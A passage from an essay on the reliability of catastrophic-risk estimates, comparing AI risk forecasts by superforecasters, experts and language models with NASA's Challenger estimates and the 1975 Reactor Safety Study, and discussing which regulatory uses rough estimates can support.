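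Ruling out the 1.5% figure would take about 200 years without such an epidemic. But forecasters can be tested sooner on related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasters' predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, the generalists with the best forecasting records, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

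After seeing the trial's results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large epidemic. The range of forecasts also narrowed notably once participants knew the results and each other's answers. This is useful evidence about who understands one step of the scenario, but it doesn't show that anyone is calibrated on the epidemic itself, which also depends on how many people want to cause one. The forecasters seem to have recognised this, because they expected the chance of an outbreak to only double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

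### When experts and superforecasters disagree

The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, shows how much informed people can still disagree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about half of the 170 participants were superforecasters and half were specialists. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again.

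One question was whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. At the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The superforecasters had better records on short-term questions, but nobody has a record on questions that take decades to resolve. The specialists knew more about AI, but they may also have entered the field because they already feared it.

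These forecasts are four years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what either group believes today. They are better evidence about whether debate resolves disagreement. After months of argument, the two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of six, whereas participants in the laboratory study moved closer together when they had new data as well as each other's views. The two exercises asked about different risks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

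A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts how much harm various AI risks might do over five years. The experts answered by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who expected minor harm could still put two points on catastrophe, which a single label would have hidden.

Agreement wouldn't prove that a forecast was right, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI models estimated the risk at 10.2% on average, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts did not agree this closely, and newer AI models agreed more closely than older ones. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models may all be repeating a figure that is common in it. A company that replaced a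 panel of experts with simulated ones could get a much narrower range without knowing any more about the risk.

### The Shuttle and the 1 in 100,000

In two famous cases, confident estimates of the chance of a rare disaster proved badly wrong. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

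A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, and that with special care NASA might get below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA objected that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, it argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

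Earlier flights also reassured managers. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several of them, but the Shuttle had returned safely each time. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and by the 3/n rule, 24 safe flights could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Feynman pointed out that the damage was evidence of danger, because the engineers had not designed the seals to erode.

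Outcomes can refute a very low estimate much faster than they can confirm one. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000, compared with 22% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

The figures exposed the disagreement, which is a point in favor of using numbers. If managers and engineers had both called the risk "low", Feynman would have had more trouble showing that their views differed by a factor of 1,000. But the figures exposed the disagreement to an inquiry, after seven people had died. NASA had already set out its argument about crewed flights in a document dated February 1985, almost a year before the accident. A number allows correction only if somebody with the power to stop a launch compares it with other estimates and asks why they differ.

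### The summary of the Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators had a similar experience a decade earlier. Their Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures. According to its press release, someone living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

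After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed outside reviewers. They couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its margins of error were "greatly understated". The study often had too little data and could not quantify failures with a shared cause. The reviewers also found it so unclear that other experts had struggled to follow its reasoning. They criticised the executive summary most sharply, because it played down both the uncertainty and the possible consequences.

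The commission accepted these findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. When staff compared nuclear power with other dangers, they also had to mention how hard it is to be confident in risk estimates far below anything experience has shown.

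The damage to licensing seems to have been limited. In March 1979, the commission's lawyer circulated an internal survey that found many mentions of the study but only three cases that needed another look (Lewis, 1979). Some staff members argued, however, that relying on the study had led to faulty decisions.

In the same statement, the commission still supported wider use of the study's method for calculating risk. It also allowed staff to use the study's figures to compare alternative designs, provided that they considered the reviewers' criticisms. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, cooling water escaped and part of the reactor core melted. The study had found that small leaks of this kind posed a greater risk than the big pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. It was therefore useful for deciding which kinds of accident to examine, even though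 its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

The reviewers could find the faults because the study had set out its calculations, however badly. This supports Murray and colleagues' reply to critics of their own uncertain figures, which is that publishing the figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The study's executive summary also shows what can go wrong when readers see only the headline number. An AI company would repeat that mistake if it published "1 in 10,000" without the inputs and range.

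### Which uses can tolerate large errors

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be good enough for some purposes, such as estimating how much a safeguard reduces risk. In the made-up biological example from earlier, better filters would cut the risk by four-fifths even if 100 groups a year attempted an attack instead of 20, because the error changes the risk with and without the better filters by the same factor.

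*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly notes that two risk models may give very different totals for yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most. Ranking scenarios against each other is less reliable, because the errors in their estimates may differ. The range for ransomware alone is 200-fold, so a threefold difference between estimates would be a poor reason to rank one attack above another.

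Companies can also use rough estimates to decide which assumption to study next, by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. If a plausible change in the number of attackers doubles the risk but a similar change in the damage per attack hardly affects it, the company should spend its research budget on estimating the number of attackers. Sometimes no input stands out, as when Murray and colleagues found that all four of theirs contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

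Rough estimates can also show whether risk is rising, as long as the method stays the same. In two of the nine cyberattack scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts believed AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. Some of the apparent fall therefore came from a change in who made the estimates.

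Certifying that a risk is below a fixed limit is much harder. Suppose a regulator allowed up to $500 million a year in damage from the ransomware scenario. The most likely figure for the AI of October 2025, $103 million, is well below that limit, but the top of the range is more than three times the limit. If the range kept the same shape, a company would need a most likely figure of about $30 million to be 95% confident of staying below the limit. Even that calculation relies on the simulated experts, who were less uncertain than the human ones.

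A total also leaves out every scenario that nobody has modelled. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests treating many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough.

The biological forecasts are good enough to justify requiring safeguards, but not good enough to show that the safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a regulator let AI add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large epidemic. The median expert expected the specified abilities to add 1.2 points without new safeguards. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would be 0.12 points, which is still over the limit. The experts expected safeguards to bring the risk "close to" the baseline, but a company would have to show that the remaining increase was at most 0.1 points, and no survey of opinion can measure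 a difference that small.
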